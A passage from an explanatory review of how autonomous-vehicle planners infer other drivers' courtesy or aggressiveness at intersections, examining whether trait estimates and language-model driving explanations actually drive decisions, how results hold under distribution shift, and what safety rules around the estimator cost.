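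The result depends on how much weight the ego vehicle gives to courtesy. With no weight, it pretended to be aggressive until the other driver yielded. With a weight of 1, it tried to make the driver yield but eventually had to give way itself, and with a weight of 10 it gave way from the start. A car that is only somewhat courteous can be harder to read than one that clearly goes or clearly waits. In the 2019 simulations, which used a different scale, the cars took 43 steps to agree at a weight of 0.05, 57 at a moderate 0.5 and 20 at 0.7.

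The penalty applies to each encounter separately, so a courteous driver could still lose a few seconds at every junction. To share the delay more evenly, a fleet would sometimes have to wait for drivers predicted to yield, losing some of the efficiency that estimating their willingness was meant to provide.

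## Whether inferred traits explain the vehicle's decisions

If an ego vehicle estimates driver traits, an engineer can look up what it had inferred about the approaching driver when it pulled out. Papers on trait inference call this interpretability, but the term covers three separate claims.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A person can read the estimate | The estimate has a plain meaning, such as "80% likely to be conservative" |
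| The estimate is correct | It matches the driver's true trait or later behaviour |
| The decision depends on the estimate | Changing the estimate alone changes the action |

An estimate of a driver's traits can be readable and correct without affecting the vehicle's decisions. Suppose a policy has learned to go whenever the gap is longer than 6 metres, and an accurate trait estimator runs beside it. If conservative drivers leave longer gaps, the screen will usually show "conservative" when the ego vehicle pulls out, but the vehicle would drive the same way without the estimator. A policy can also depend heavily on a wrong estimate, in which case the estimate does explain the resulting bad decision.

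### Displays and maps

Ma and colleagues compare designs by how much interpretable information a person can get from the trained policy. A standard policy gives only the probability of each target speed. Their own system adds a picture of the intersection. The colour of each car shows the driver's true trait, and a circle at the car's centre shows the inferred one. A red circle on a green car means the estimator has mistaken a conservative driver for an aggressive one. Purple lines connect the cars that exchange messages in the graph network.

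The lines explain less than the circles. The designers decided in advance which cars to connect, so a line appears whether or not the message had any effect. In the best-performing design, the graph network only infers traits and a separate LSTM controls the ego vehicle, so the lines do not show how the vehicle chose its action. The cars' colours show their true traits, which are available only in simulation, so an engineer could not check the circles against them on a real road.

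Liu and colleagues instead plot each trajectory as a point, using its two-number code as coordinates. Conservative and aggressive drivers form two overlapping clusters, but position within a cluster also depends on other factors. Near the centre of each cluster, faster cars are towards the lower left and slower ones towards the upper right. Trajectories in which the car ahead left the simulated road are spread around the edge.

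Two neighbouring points on the map may therefore share a trait, a speed or an empty road ahead. A driver's point may move because the driver has become more aggressive, or because the car in front has gone out of view. The axes have no names, and the colours that make the clusters visible come from the simulator's trait labels. Recorded traffic has no such labels, so someone would have to examine trajectories from each part of the map and decide what they had in common. This would bring back some of the human judgement about driving style that training without labels was meant to avoid.

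A simple classifier recovers the trait from these codes with 98% accuracy, which supports the second claim. This result doesn't show which part of the code the policy uses. The code also reflects other cars' speed, which the policy does not receive directly, so some of the code's usefulness to the policy may be unrelated to the trait.

### Changing the estimate

Li and colleagues tested the third claim by altering the inferred states before the policy received them. In one test, they relabeled each conservative driver as aggressive with probability 0.5. In the other, they did the reverse.

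| Change to the estimates | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative to aggressive | fewer | more |
| Aggressive to conservative | more | slightly fewer |

The false information reduced collisions because it made the ego vehicle wait for drivers who would have let it in, which wastes time but is safe. The opposite change made it pull out in front of drivers who were not going to yield.

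This is stronger evidence than a display because the estimate and the action are both based on the same observed motion. They would tend to agree even if neither affected the other, as in the example of the 6-metre rule. Altering the estimate tests whether it affects the action. One change made the policy more cautious and the other made it less cautious, as expected if an estimate of "aggressive" makes the policy more likely to wait. If bad inputs had merely disrupted the policy, there would be no reason for the two changes to have opposite effects.

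However, the policy also receives the raw motion of every car, and the experiment does not measure how much that contributes. It shows that the labels affect collision and timeout rates over many episodes, but many individual decisions might have been the same without them. To explain one decision, an engineer could freeze the scene, change one driver's estimated trait and run the policy again. Suppose the probability of going falls from 0.7 to 0.1 when the nearest driver is relabeled "aggressive", but stays at 0.7 when a distant driver is. That would mean the decision depended on the nearest driver's inferred trait but not on the distant driver's.

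Even this test may not show how the policy normally uses the trait label. The policy trained on true traits, so it rarely encountered a driver who was labeled "aggressive" but moved like a conservative one, and it may respond unusually to that contradiction.

The inferred trait also doesn't explain the estimator's own output. "The driver was 95% likely to be conservative" may be a good account of why the ego vehicle went, but the 95% comes from another neural network. An engineer who wants to know which movements produced that figure still has to explain a neural network's output.

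### Reading one scene

Li and colleagues illustrate their system with four moments from the left turn with pedestrians described earlier. They label each nearby car with the probability that its driver is conservative and an interactivity score, which measures how much the ego vehicle's presence changes that car's predicted path.

At the start, the network classifies both conservative drivers with high confidence, but only the one who has not yet reached the ego vehicle's path has a high score. Judging by both numbers, this driver can still respond and will probably make room. The score falls once the ego vehicle has crossed.

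The two aggressive drivers waiting for the pedestrians have low scores, and the ego vehicle turns despite their trait.

The two numbers do not fully explain the turn, because an aggressive driver who ignored the ego vehicle could have the same ones, and turning in front of that driver would cause a crash. The turn is safe because of the pedestrians, who appear in the picture but are not reflected in either number. A person looking at the display has to infer this reason, and it is only a plausible guess that the policy used it. Rerunning the scene without the pedestrians would test that guess. The relabelling experiment does not help here because it changed the drivers' inferred states, not their interactivity scores.

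### Why attention weights are weaker evidence

Li and colleagues present the inferred states and interactivity scores as the explanation for the vehicle's decisions, rather than attention weights, although their encoder uses graph attention. Attention weights seem simpler because they give each car a number for its relevance, but Li and colleagues object that these weights can be small for important road users and large for irrelevant ones. Weights on image pixels are also hard to connect to particular cars.

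The arithmetic shows one way that weights can mislead. In Liu and colleagues' policy, each car's contribution is its weight α multiplied by a list of features *e*:

$$c_i = \alpha_i e_i$$

Suppose one car has a weight of 0.8 and a feature value of 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a feature value of 2. Their contributions are 0.08 and 0.4. The second car contributes five times as much, although its weight is a quarter as large.

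A large weight also doesn't indicate whether a car's driver is about to yield or to block the turn, since either could produce it. In networks that pass messages between cars before applying the weights, one car's features may already contain information about its neighbours.

Liu and colleagues interpret the lower completion rate without attention as evidence that the module lets the policy focus on the cars that matter most. The result shows that the module helps, but not that the car with the largest attention weight was the reason for a particular decision. The weights can suggest which car to investigate. As with traits, the way to check is to change or remove that car and see whether the action changes.

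### Reasons stated in language

Many driving models from 2025 and 2026 are vision-language-action models, which take camera images as input and produce a written reason along with a planned path. The written reason can include causes that a trait label leaves out, such as pedestrians blocking another car.

*DriveFoundry* (Xiaomi EV, 2026) presents a model trained partly on questions about what would happen if a scene were different. In one example, a white car is crossing a T-intersection, and the question is whether it would be inviting the ego vehicle to enter if it slowed down. The answer is "not necessarily", because the car may be turning, following a queue or reacting to something out of view. The fact that it is still in the way is stronger evidence than a possible intention to yield. According to another answer, flashing headlights do not prove that an oncoming driver is giving way,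 although most respondents in the UK survey described earlier took them as a sign of it.

These answers are sensible, and human ratings suggest that the model's reasons are often accurate. Annotators judged its explanations of 298 difficult scenes without knowing which model had produced them. An explanation passed if it identified the important factors, gave the right decisions, connected the two correctly and invented nothing. The pass rate was 84.2%, compared with 78.5% for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super. This is evidence for the second claim. *DriveFoundry* acknowledges that such tests measure agreement with reviewed labels and that controlled changes to scenes are still needed.

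The design also makes it hard to treat the text as the cause of the action. The model's causal step passes internal numerical representations to the planner, not the written sentence. On its fastest setting, the model skips that step and goes directly to proposing and scoring paths, so a written reason for the decision would describe a step that didn't run.

Adding the causal step improved driving decisions, raising the pass rate from 60.5% to 84.5% in 200 clips that tested whether roadworks blocked the lane. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. The roadworks result shows functional reasoning. When Gammelli and Pavone had people evaluate a leading driving model, better reasoning did not consistently go with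 better paths.

In some designs, the path cannot depend on the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes models that produce both from the same visual features, without using the text to produce the path. One reason for this design is that writing a long explanation takes too long for real-time driving.

### Tests of whether the text matters

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran the closest equivalent to the relabelling experiment. They changed the meaning of the reasons that four driving models had written, then let each model plan again from the same images. For example, they replaced a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the road was clear.

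Any change of wording can shift the output slightly, so they also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

$$\text{effect of meaning} = d_{\text{changed meaning}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the new path and the original one. If reversing the reason moved the path by 0.5 metres and paraphrasing it moved the path by 0.4 metres, only 0.1 metres would be due to the change in meaning.

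Changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras. In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to erase the object a model had named as its reason, then let the model produce a new reason and path. They conclude that the stated reasons are only weakly connected to the driving.

That does not necessarily make the models worse drivers. A model whose cameras show a pedestrian should not drive on because of a sentence saying that the road is clear. As with the policy that also receives raw motion, a weak response may mean that the model used better evidence from elsewhere. Blanking every camera is also an extreme change, so an effect can be small by comparison and still matter. But if the model would have done much the same after writing the opposite, the sentence is a poor explanation of what it did.

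*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models that answer causal questions more accurately also plan better paths. It tested ten driving models and three general ones on 7,285 questions about causes in recorded scenes, and also checked planned paths under altered conditions. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and there was no significant correlation across models between answer accuracy and path quality. But with about ten driving models, only a correlation above roughly 0.6 would be statistically significant. The comparison also can't show whether a particular model acts on its own reasons.

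Another test gave a different result for one of the models that Manalu and colleagues studied. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark VLADriveBench, reasoning affects the actions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of another model, ORION. VLADriveBench ran the models in a driving simulator, whereas Manalu and colleagues measured changes to single planned paths. Small changes to each plan could add up over a drive, which might explain the disagreement, but neither result settles it.

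For now, the evidence that the vehicle's decisions depend on the stated explanation is clearer for Li and colleagues' trait labels than for written reasons. Labels are also easier to test, because an engineer can switch one without rewriting a sentence and controlling for its wording, but they can express very little.

### Who would use the explanation

Ma and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues report no user studies, so their papers do not show whether trait displays help engineers, passengers or crash investigators. The finding that comes closest to evidence of practical use is that estimation and forecasting errors caused most of the collisions in Li and colleagues' system. From this, an engineer would know to improve the estimator and predictor before the policy, but Li and colleagues had the simulator's true labels to check against.

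A crash investigator would not have those labels. Suppose the ego vehicle pulled out because it was 95% sure that a driver was conservative, and the driver did not brake. At the yielding rates in Li and colleagues' simulator, drivers given that estimate would yield 86% of the time, so about one in seven would not yield even if the estimate were perfectly calibrated. The investigator could not tell from one crash whether the estimator was wrong or the policy had accepted too much risk. To find out, the investigator would need records of how often drivers yielded across many encounters with similar estimates.

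## Whether the gains hold outside the training simulator

A stated probability of 95% is correct only in traffic that resembles the estimator's training traffic. Li and colleagues trained their system with equal numbers of conservative and aggressive drivers. Suppose a driver's movements lead this estimator to output a 90% probability of "conservative". Because the two kinds of driver were equally common in training, such movements must be nine times as likely from a conservative driver as from an aggressive one. Where only one driver in ten is conservative, the same movements leave the odds even:

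$$\frac{P(\text{conservative} \mid o)}{P(\text{aggressive} \mid o)} = 9 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1$$

The network still outputs 90% because its weights have not changed. This is distribution shift, a difference between the training traffic and the traffic where a system is later used.

### More aggressive traffic

Li and colleagues tested their policies with 70% and 90% aggressive drivers. At their simulator's yielding rates, the share of drivers who intend to yield falls from 50% in training to 34% and 18%, respectively. When 90% of drivers are aggressive, half of those who yield are aggressive too, so an ego vehicle that went only in front of conservative drivers would miss half of its chances to go. Estimating intention therefore matters more as conservative drivers become rarer.

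In every mix of drivers, policies with inferred traits and intentions completed many more turns than the same policies without them. The full system's lead over Ma and colleagues' earlier method widened as aggressive drivers became more common. When 90% of drivers were aggressive, many failures of the policies without inference were timeouts. Completion rates do not distinguish collisions from timeouts, so the comparison does not show whether overconfident estimates led to more crashes.

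A policy trained at the four-way intersection did about as well at a T-intersection as one trained at the T-intersection itself. The T-intersection was an easier problem, though, with no pedestrians and no cars facing the ego vehicle.

Ma and colleagues also reduced the share of conservative drivers, and their method's advantage grew as the traffic became harder. However, they report each method's completion rate relative to the average of all the methods in the same traffic, so the advantage could grow even if the method almost stopped completing turns. For example, a method that completes 30% of turns when the average is 20% scores 1.5. If more aggressive traffic cut those figures to 4% and 2%, it would score 2.

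In a second test, they varied how much drivers of the same type differ from one another. The range of gaps for each type is 0.3 wide in training. They changed this width but kept the averages at 0.65 of the original gap for conservative drivers and 0.55 for aggressive ones. Their method again did best and was the least sensitive to the change.

A wider range of gaps can mislead an estimator. In training, a gap of 0.75 can only come from a conservative driver. If the width of each range doubles to 0.6, conservative drivers choose gaps from 0.35 to 0.95 and aggressive ones from 0.25 to 0.85, so a gap of 0.75 is equally likely from either. An estimator trained on the original ranges would still classify the driver as conservative with certainty. This kind of shift causes errors in near-certain estimates, which matter most when the crash penalty is heavy.

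### A planner with the wrong driver model

Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran a similar test on their freeway planners. They scaled the width of each driver parameter's true range by a factor of 0.2 to 2 without changing the planners' assumptions. At a factor of 2, for example, drivers' desired time gaps run from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, while the planners still assume 1 to 2 seconds.

The planner lost little or no performance when real drivers varied less than it assumed, but its results became significantly worse when they varied more, both in absolute terms and compared with a planner that knew every driver's parameters.

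A likely reason is that the particle filter's initial estimates all fall inside the assumed range, so it may never reach the true value, however many observations it receives. At 30 metres per second, a driver who wants a half-second gap will close to about 15 metres, but the most aggressive driver in the planner's model wants 30 metres. The planner will therefore overestimate how much room this driver will leave.

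Wrong assumptions about the correlation between parameters did less harm. Whether planners assumed independence or perfect correlation, their performance fell gradually as the actual correlation moved further from the assumed one. Assuming correlation did help when the parameters were fully correlated.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer conclude that designers should assume a wider range of drivers than they expect the car to meet. The same advice would suit a neural network, which can be trained on a wider range of simulated behaviour. A network trained this way would be less confident about ordinary drivers, but it would also make confident mistakes less often.

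In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's test, the simulated drivers still follow the IDM and the MOBIL lane-change rule, as the planner assumes, and only the planner's parameter values are wrong. They call the driver model the main weakness of their study, because both formulas were developed to reproduce large-scale traffic flow. A human driver who waves someone in or hasn't looked up follows neither formula, whatever the parameter values.

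### What an emergency brake hides

In the intersection simulators of Ma and colleagues and Li and colleagues, the ego vehicle brakes automatically, so their published results reflect the policy and the brake together. An episode counts as a success even if the ego vehicle pulls out in front of a driver who will not yield, stops a metre short, waits and then completes the turn.

The brake can also make a large difference in judgement look small. Suppose a policy without inference makes ten dangerous attempts per hundred episodes and a policy with inference makes four. If the brake prevents nine in ten of these attempts from ending in a collision, the collision rates are 1% and 0.4%, a difference of only 0.6 percentage points. Other drivers would still experience every dangerous attempt, and passengers would feel the braking.

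A policy that trains with the brake may also learn to rely on it. Without the brake, the rewards of +2 for a turn and −2 for a collision make going worthwhile above a 50% chance of yielding. Let *c* be the share of failed attempts that the brake turns into a harmless stop worth nothing. Going is then better when

$$2p - 2(1-p)(1-c) > 0$$

At *c* = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 9%, so reinforcement learning would reward pulling out in front of drivers who will almost certainly refuse to yield. On a wet road, or with a slower brake, the same policy would be dangerous, and the danger would not show up in its simulator results.

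The brake reacts to distance, so it is least useful once the ego vehicle is in the other car's lane, where stopping leaves it in the path of a driver who may not brake. This may help explain why Li and colleagues attribute most of their remaining collisions to wrong estimates of internal states and inaccurate path predictions. If the ego vehicle misclassifies an aggressive driver as yielding, it proceeds with the turn at up to 4.5 metres per second and may have nowhere safe to stop by the time the brake triggers.

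Errors in the path forecasts can have the same result. The forecasts determine the interactivity scores, so a bad forecast can make a driver who will not react look open to negotiation.

### Left turns recorded in Shanghai

Recorded traffic does not depend on the simulator's assumptions about how people drive. Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, filmed afternoon rush-hour traffic at a Shanghai junction where drivers turning left must cross oncoming traffic that has priority. The junction's signals do not separate these two streams. The researchers extracted 613 encounters between one left-turning car and one oncoming car from 210 left-turn and 801 straight-through trajectories.

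They scored each driver with an angle they call the interaction preference value, which is similar to SVO. It weighs the driver's own progress against a shared interest in keeping the two cars apart; SVO uses the other driver's reward in place of that shared interest. In both, zero is egoistic, positive angles are cooperative and negative angles are competitive. They estimated the value much as Schwarting and colleagues estimated SVO, by comparing predicted paths with the recorded one.

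The table lists average scores in degrees and, assuming constant speed, each car's time to the crossing point at the start of the encounter.

| What the left-turning driver did | Left-turner's score | Oncoming driver's score | Left-turner's time | Oncoming driver's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielded | 11° | 1° | 7.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Went first, cooperatively | 15° | 3° | 3.1 s | 5.8 s |
| Went first, competitively | −19° | −2° | 4.8 s | 8.3 s |

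An ego vehicle turning left needs to judge the oncoming driver, but oncoming drivers' average scores are close to zero whether they went first or second. The arrival times differ far more. Left-turners who yielded were due at the crossing point 5.6 seconds after the oncoming car, while those who went first were due about 3 seconds before it. In a typical encounter, the driver due to arrive first went first, and the oncoming driver had little to give up.

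The scores therefore seem to reflect the right of way and the timing more than the person. Drivers look selfish when they have priority and cooperative when they don't, but the same person can have priority on one trip and not on the next. Among left-turning drivers, the competitive ones tended to have more time to spare than the cooperative ones, although the evidence for this is weak (*p* = 0.07). The gaps between the two cars at the crossing point did not differ significantly.

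Drivers' behavior varied somewhat around these averages. Oncoming drivers' scores were more spread out in encounters where the left-turner went first, and a few of these drivers gave up a clear advantage. In one case, the oncoming car would have arrived first but kept slowing down. The left-turner accelerated through the opening, then eased off once it was safe, and the two cars passed the crossing point about 3 seconds apart. The left-turner's score changed from competitive to cooperative during the turn. Zhao and colleagues note that drivers with priority are rarely this cooperative.

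Researchers would need to observe the same driver in several situations to separate the driver's traits from the effects of the situation. The Shanghai recording shows each trajectory once, at one junction. It includes about three encounters per left-turning trajectory, but these happened moments apart, and the published averages combine them. The recording also has no equivalent of the 90% and 10% yielding rates in Li and colleagues' simulator, because nobody measured the drivers' traits independently of their behavior.

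The scores still had some predictive value. Estimating them during an encounter reduced the average error in predicted position by 9.0% and the error at the end of the forecast by 14.5%. The forecasts covered only 1.2 seconds, much less than a left turn usually takes. Zhao and colleagues also tuned the model's other parameters on the same recording.

### A score that measures who will arrive first

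Tong, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation*, used recordings from a US T-junction without signals, which is closer to the ego vehicle's usual problem. Their version of SVO is

$$\varphi = \arctan\left(\frac{\hat v / \hat d}{v / d}\right)$$

where *v* and *d* are a driver's speed and distance to the conflict point, and the hats mark the other driver's. Distance divided by speed is the time to arrival, so the angle depends only on the ratio of the two arrival times. A driver who is 2 seconds away when the other is 4 seconds away gets 27°, on the selfish side of an even balance. Swap the times and the driver gets 63°, close to altruistic. Neither has made any choice. Wang and colleagues' angle for freeway lane changes, described earlier, has the same flaw, and adding distance does not remove it.

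Tong and colleagues rewarded a reinforcement learning policy for reproducing the angles in the recordings. They compared it with a policy rewarded for reproducing speeds and with a network that copied recorded actions. The table shows how often the simulated cars reached the conflict point in the same order as the real ones.

| Method | 215 training encounters | 17 test encounters |
|---|---|---|
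| Rewarded for matching the angle | 81.9% | 94.1% |
| Rewarded for matching speed | 64.7% | 76.5% |
| Copied recorded actions | 72.1% | 64.7% |

The test figures correspond to 16, 13 and 11 correct encounters out of 17. With so few encounters, the best method's true rate could plausibly be as low as about 71%, and it probably scored higher in testing than in training by luck. The angle also encodes which car is closer to arriving, so rewarding a policy for matching it directly helps the policy get the order right.

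More importantly, the policy chose the acceleration of both cars, so it never had to judge another driver's willingness to yield. The experiment is evidence about how to imitate pairs of drivers, but it does not show whether an ego vehicle could use the angle to decide when to go.

### Drivers yielding to pedestrians

*Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger set of real yielding decisions, from 3,314 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at 18 Minnesota intersections without signals. Language models predicted whether the driver yielded in each encounter. They received a description of the encounter, an outline of how to reason about it, two worked examples and a summary of known patterns, some of which came from the same dataset. Models that accept images also received a picture of the intersection.

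GPT-4o was right 91.1% of the time, compared with 88.1% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted factors. The other three language models scored between 70.2% and 85.5%. The published precision and recall imply that drivers yielded in about 44% of the test encounters, so always predicting that the driver would not yield would have been right about 56% of the time.

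These predictions used the car's speed, the road, the surroundings and the pedestrians, but no information about the individual driver's history or style. Yielding rates ranged from zero at two sites, which had only 20 and 46 encounters, to 70% at the busiest. They were 69% at crossings with standard markings and 10% at unmarked ones. An estimator that ignored location would attribute such differences to how courteous or selfish the drivers were.

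Speed was the strongest predictor. Cars averaged 10 mph when the driver yielded and 27 mph when the driver did not, and each extra mile per hour lowered the odds of yielding by 21% in the regression. But a driver who yields usually slows down, so a low speed may be part of yielding. A model that relies on speed may detect the decision after the driver has made it, which is less useful to a car that must decide early.

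The findings do not transfer directly to a car waiting at a side road, because drivers often have a legal duty to yield to a pedestrian at a crossing but not to a waiting car, and hitting a pedestrian is a different kind of risk from hitting a car. The test encounters also came from the same 18 sites as the training data, so Yang and colleagues did not measure how well the methods work at a new intersection. Still, the differences between sites are large enough to suggest that an ego vehicle should combine what it observes about a driver with how people usually behave at that place.

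### Planners facing drivers with recorded scores

Zhao and colleagues made their simulated driving test somewhat more realistic by giving each simulated driver a score drawn at random from those of the recorded drivers. The ego vehicle had to turn left across an endless stream of these drivers' cars, which started 10 to 15 metres apart. The planners differed in what they assumed about the oncoming drivers.

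| Planner | What it did |
|---|---|
| Treats oncoming cars as moving obstacles | Crossed only in large gaps |
| Assumes every driver is selfish, and models the interaction as a game | Came to a standstill when it had no time advantage |
| Estimates each driver's score | Also crossed in smaller gaps when the driver was cooperative |
| Estimates scores and acts competitively towards cooperative drivers | Took still narrower gaps, with some crashes |
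| Does the same, and models how the driver will respond | Used cooperative drivers' offers most often |

The standstill shows how a pessimistic assumption can be self-fulfilling. Once the ego vehicle had stopped, even a cooperative driver had no reason to slow down for it, so the planner, which assumed other drivers would not yield, never observed one yielding.

The crashes suggest that adding an estimate of other drivers' cooperativeness to an otherwise simple planner can be unsafe. The planner that crashed identified cooperative drivers in the same way as the safer planners, but it predicted their paths separately from its own plan, so it acted assertively without accounting for how the other driver would respond.

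The comparison does not isolate the value of the estimate, because the two planners also have different objectives. The planner that treats cars as obstacles optimizes only its own progress, while the one that estimates scores gives equal weight to its own progress and the shared interest in avoiding conflict. The simulated drivers differ from one another only in the quantity that the planner estimates, an advantage no planner would have on a road. The estimation method is also too slow to run in real time if it looks more than five steps ahead.

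### Why fleet crash records cannot isolate the estimator

Liu, Ma, Li, Zhao and their respective colleagues all tested their planners in simulation. Robotaxi services such as Waymo One and Baidu's Apollo Go, which Tong and colleagues mention, operate among human drivers on real roads. According to research cited by Zhao and colleagues, failed interactions are a key contributor to crashes involving autonomous vehicles. Zhao and colleagues add that the usual cause is a poor understanding of drivers' unwritten customs, since the vehicles rarely break traffic law.

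A fleet's crash rate depends on its sensors, reaction time, speed and choice of roads, as well as on any judgement its software makes about other drivers. Autonomous vehicles also have the advantage of never being drunk or tired. A fleet could therefore have a lower crash rate than human drivers even if its software didn't estimate other drivers' traits.

Even a count limited to crashes at intersections would not show whether the software judges other drivers well. A low rate of turning crashes could also mean that it waits for very large gaps or that the route planner avoids difficult left turns. Excessive caution can also replace turning crashes with rear-end crashes, for instance if the driver behind expects the car to go and hits it when it hesitates. Sunberg and Kochenderfer cite evidence that driving too cautiously, in a way human drivers would not, can be unsafe.

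It may not be clear which fleets use trait inference, because a large network trained on driving data can learn to respond to signs of aggression without outputting a trait. Bouton and colleagues suspected that their simplest merging network did this. The relevant comparison is between two versions of the same software on the same roads, one with the trait estimate and one without.

Crashes are too rare to make that comparison quickly. Suppose a fleet has one relevant crash per million miles and adding an estimator would prevent a fifth of those crashes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the operator would have to drive about 350 million miles with each version. The rest of the software would almost certainly change during that time.

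### Putting a safety rule around the estimator

Engineers who cannot prove that an estimator works in new traffic can still limit the harm when it fails. Li and colleagues leave guaranteed safety to future work. One partial measure is to penalise risk during training. In *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, Dong and Guo (2025) train a network to predict long-term collision risk from recent traffic and actions, and include the prediction in the reward. The network does not estimate any driver's trait. They report better safety and efficiency in simulation. But their policy controls every car within 30 metres of the junction, so it does not face human drivers who may refuse to yield. The penalty also discourages dangerous actions without ruling them out.

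A separate safety rule blocks unsafe actions. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's freeway planner, for example, may choose only accelerations that would let the ego vehicle stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as physically possible. The planner's beliefs about other drivers affect only its choice among the remaining actions.

At an intersection, the equivalent rule could let the ego vehicle enter a lane only if it can clear that lane before the next car arrives, even if the other driver never brakes. If the ego vehicle needs 3 seconds and the other car is approaching at 8 metres per second, that car must be more than 24 metres away. Wrongly judging the other driver to be courteous can then do little harm, as long as that driver does not speed up. If the rule also allows for acceleration at 2 m/s², the required distance rises to 33 metres.

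This protection has a price, because the gaps that the rule forbids are the ones in which willingness to yield matters. Under the strict rule, the estimate can never justify pulling out in front of a driver who would have to brake. If cars arrive at random at an average rate of *q* per second and the ego vehicle needs a gap of τ seconds, its average wait is

$$W = \frac{e^{q\tau} - 1 - q\tau}{q}$$

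| Traffic in one lane | Needs 3 s | Needs 5 s | Needs 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car every 5 seconds on average | 1 s | 4 s | 12 s |
| One car every 2 seconds on average | 4 s | 17 s | 99 s |

A generous margin adds a few seconds in light traffic, but in dense traffic the wait grows so fast that the ego vehicle may hardly ever go. This is partly why the collision-free timing rule that Isele and colleagues tested ran out of time in most trials on a busy six-lane road.

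Drivers who yield could shorten the wait. Even in Li and colleagues' harshest mix, 18% of drivers mean to yield. If one car arrives every 2 seconds, the first such driver would arrive after about 11 seconds on average. An ego vehicle that recognised that driver perfectly would save almost 90 seconds compared with waiting for an 8-second gap.

A compromise is to take braking into account once it is visible. Suppose a car is 20 metres away and travelling at 8 metres per second. At constant speed it would arrive in 2.5 seconds, too soon for a 3-second turn. If the driver brakes at 3 m/s², then after 1.3 seconds the car is about 12 metres away at about 4 metres per second. At that speed it would take about 3 seconds to arrive, which gives the ego vehicle time to turn. Before then, the ego vehicle can use its estimate of each driver's willingness to yield to decide when to edge forward.

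Even so, this rule depends on the driver not changing their mind. If the driver accelerated again at 3 m/s², the car would arrive in 1.8 seconds. The rule also doesn't account for a driver who would brake only after the ego vehicle had pulled out. Sunberg and Kochenderfer accept that an absolute guarantee of safety is often impossible, because another driver can force a collision by behaving badly enough.

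The rule adds less protection if it tends to fail when the estimator does. Suppose the estimator is wrong about 4% of the drivers it predicts will yield, and the rule fails to stop one in a hundred of the resulting dangerous turns. If the two failures are independent, the ego vehicle crashes in one turn out of 2,500. But both may rely on the same measurement of the other car's speed. If an error in that measurement makes a fast car look slow, the estimator may classify the driver as yielding and the rule may calculate that there is enough time to turn. If such shared errors made the rule fail in one dangerous turn out of five, the ego vehicle would crash in one turn out of 125.
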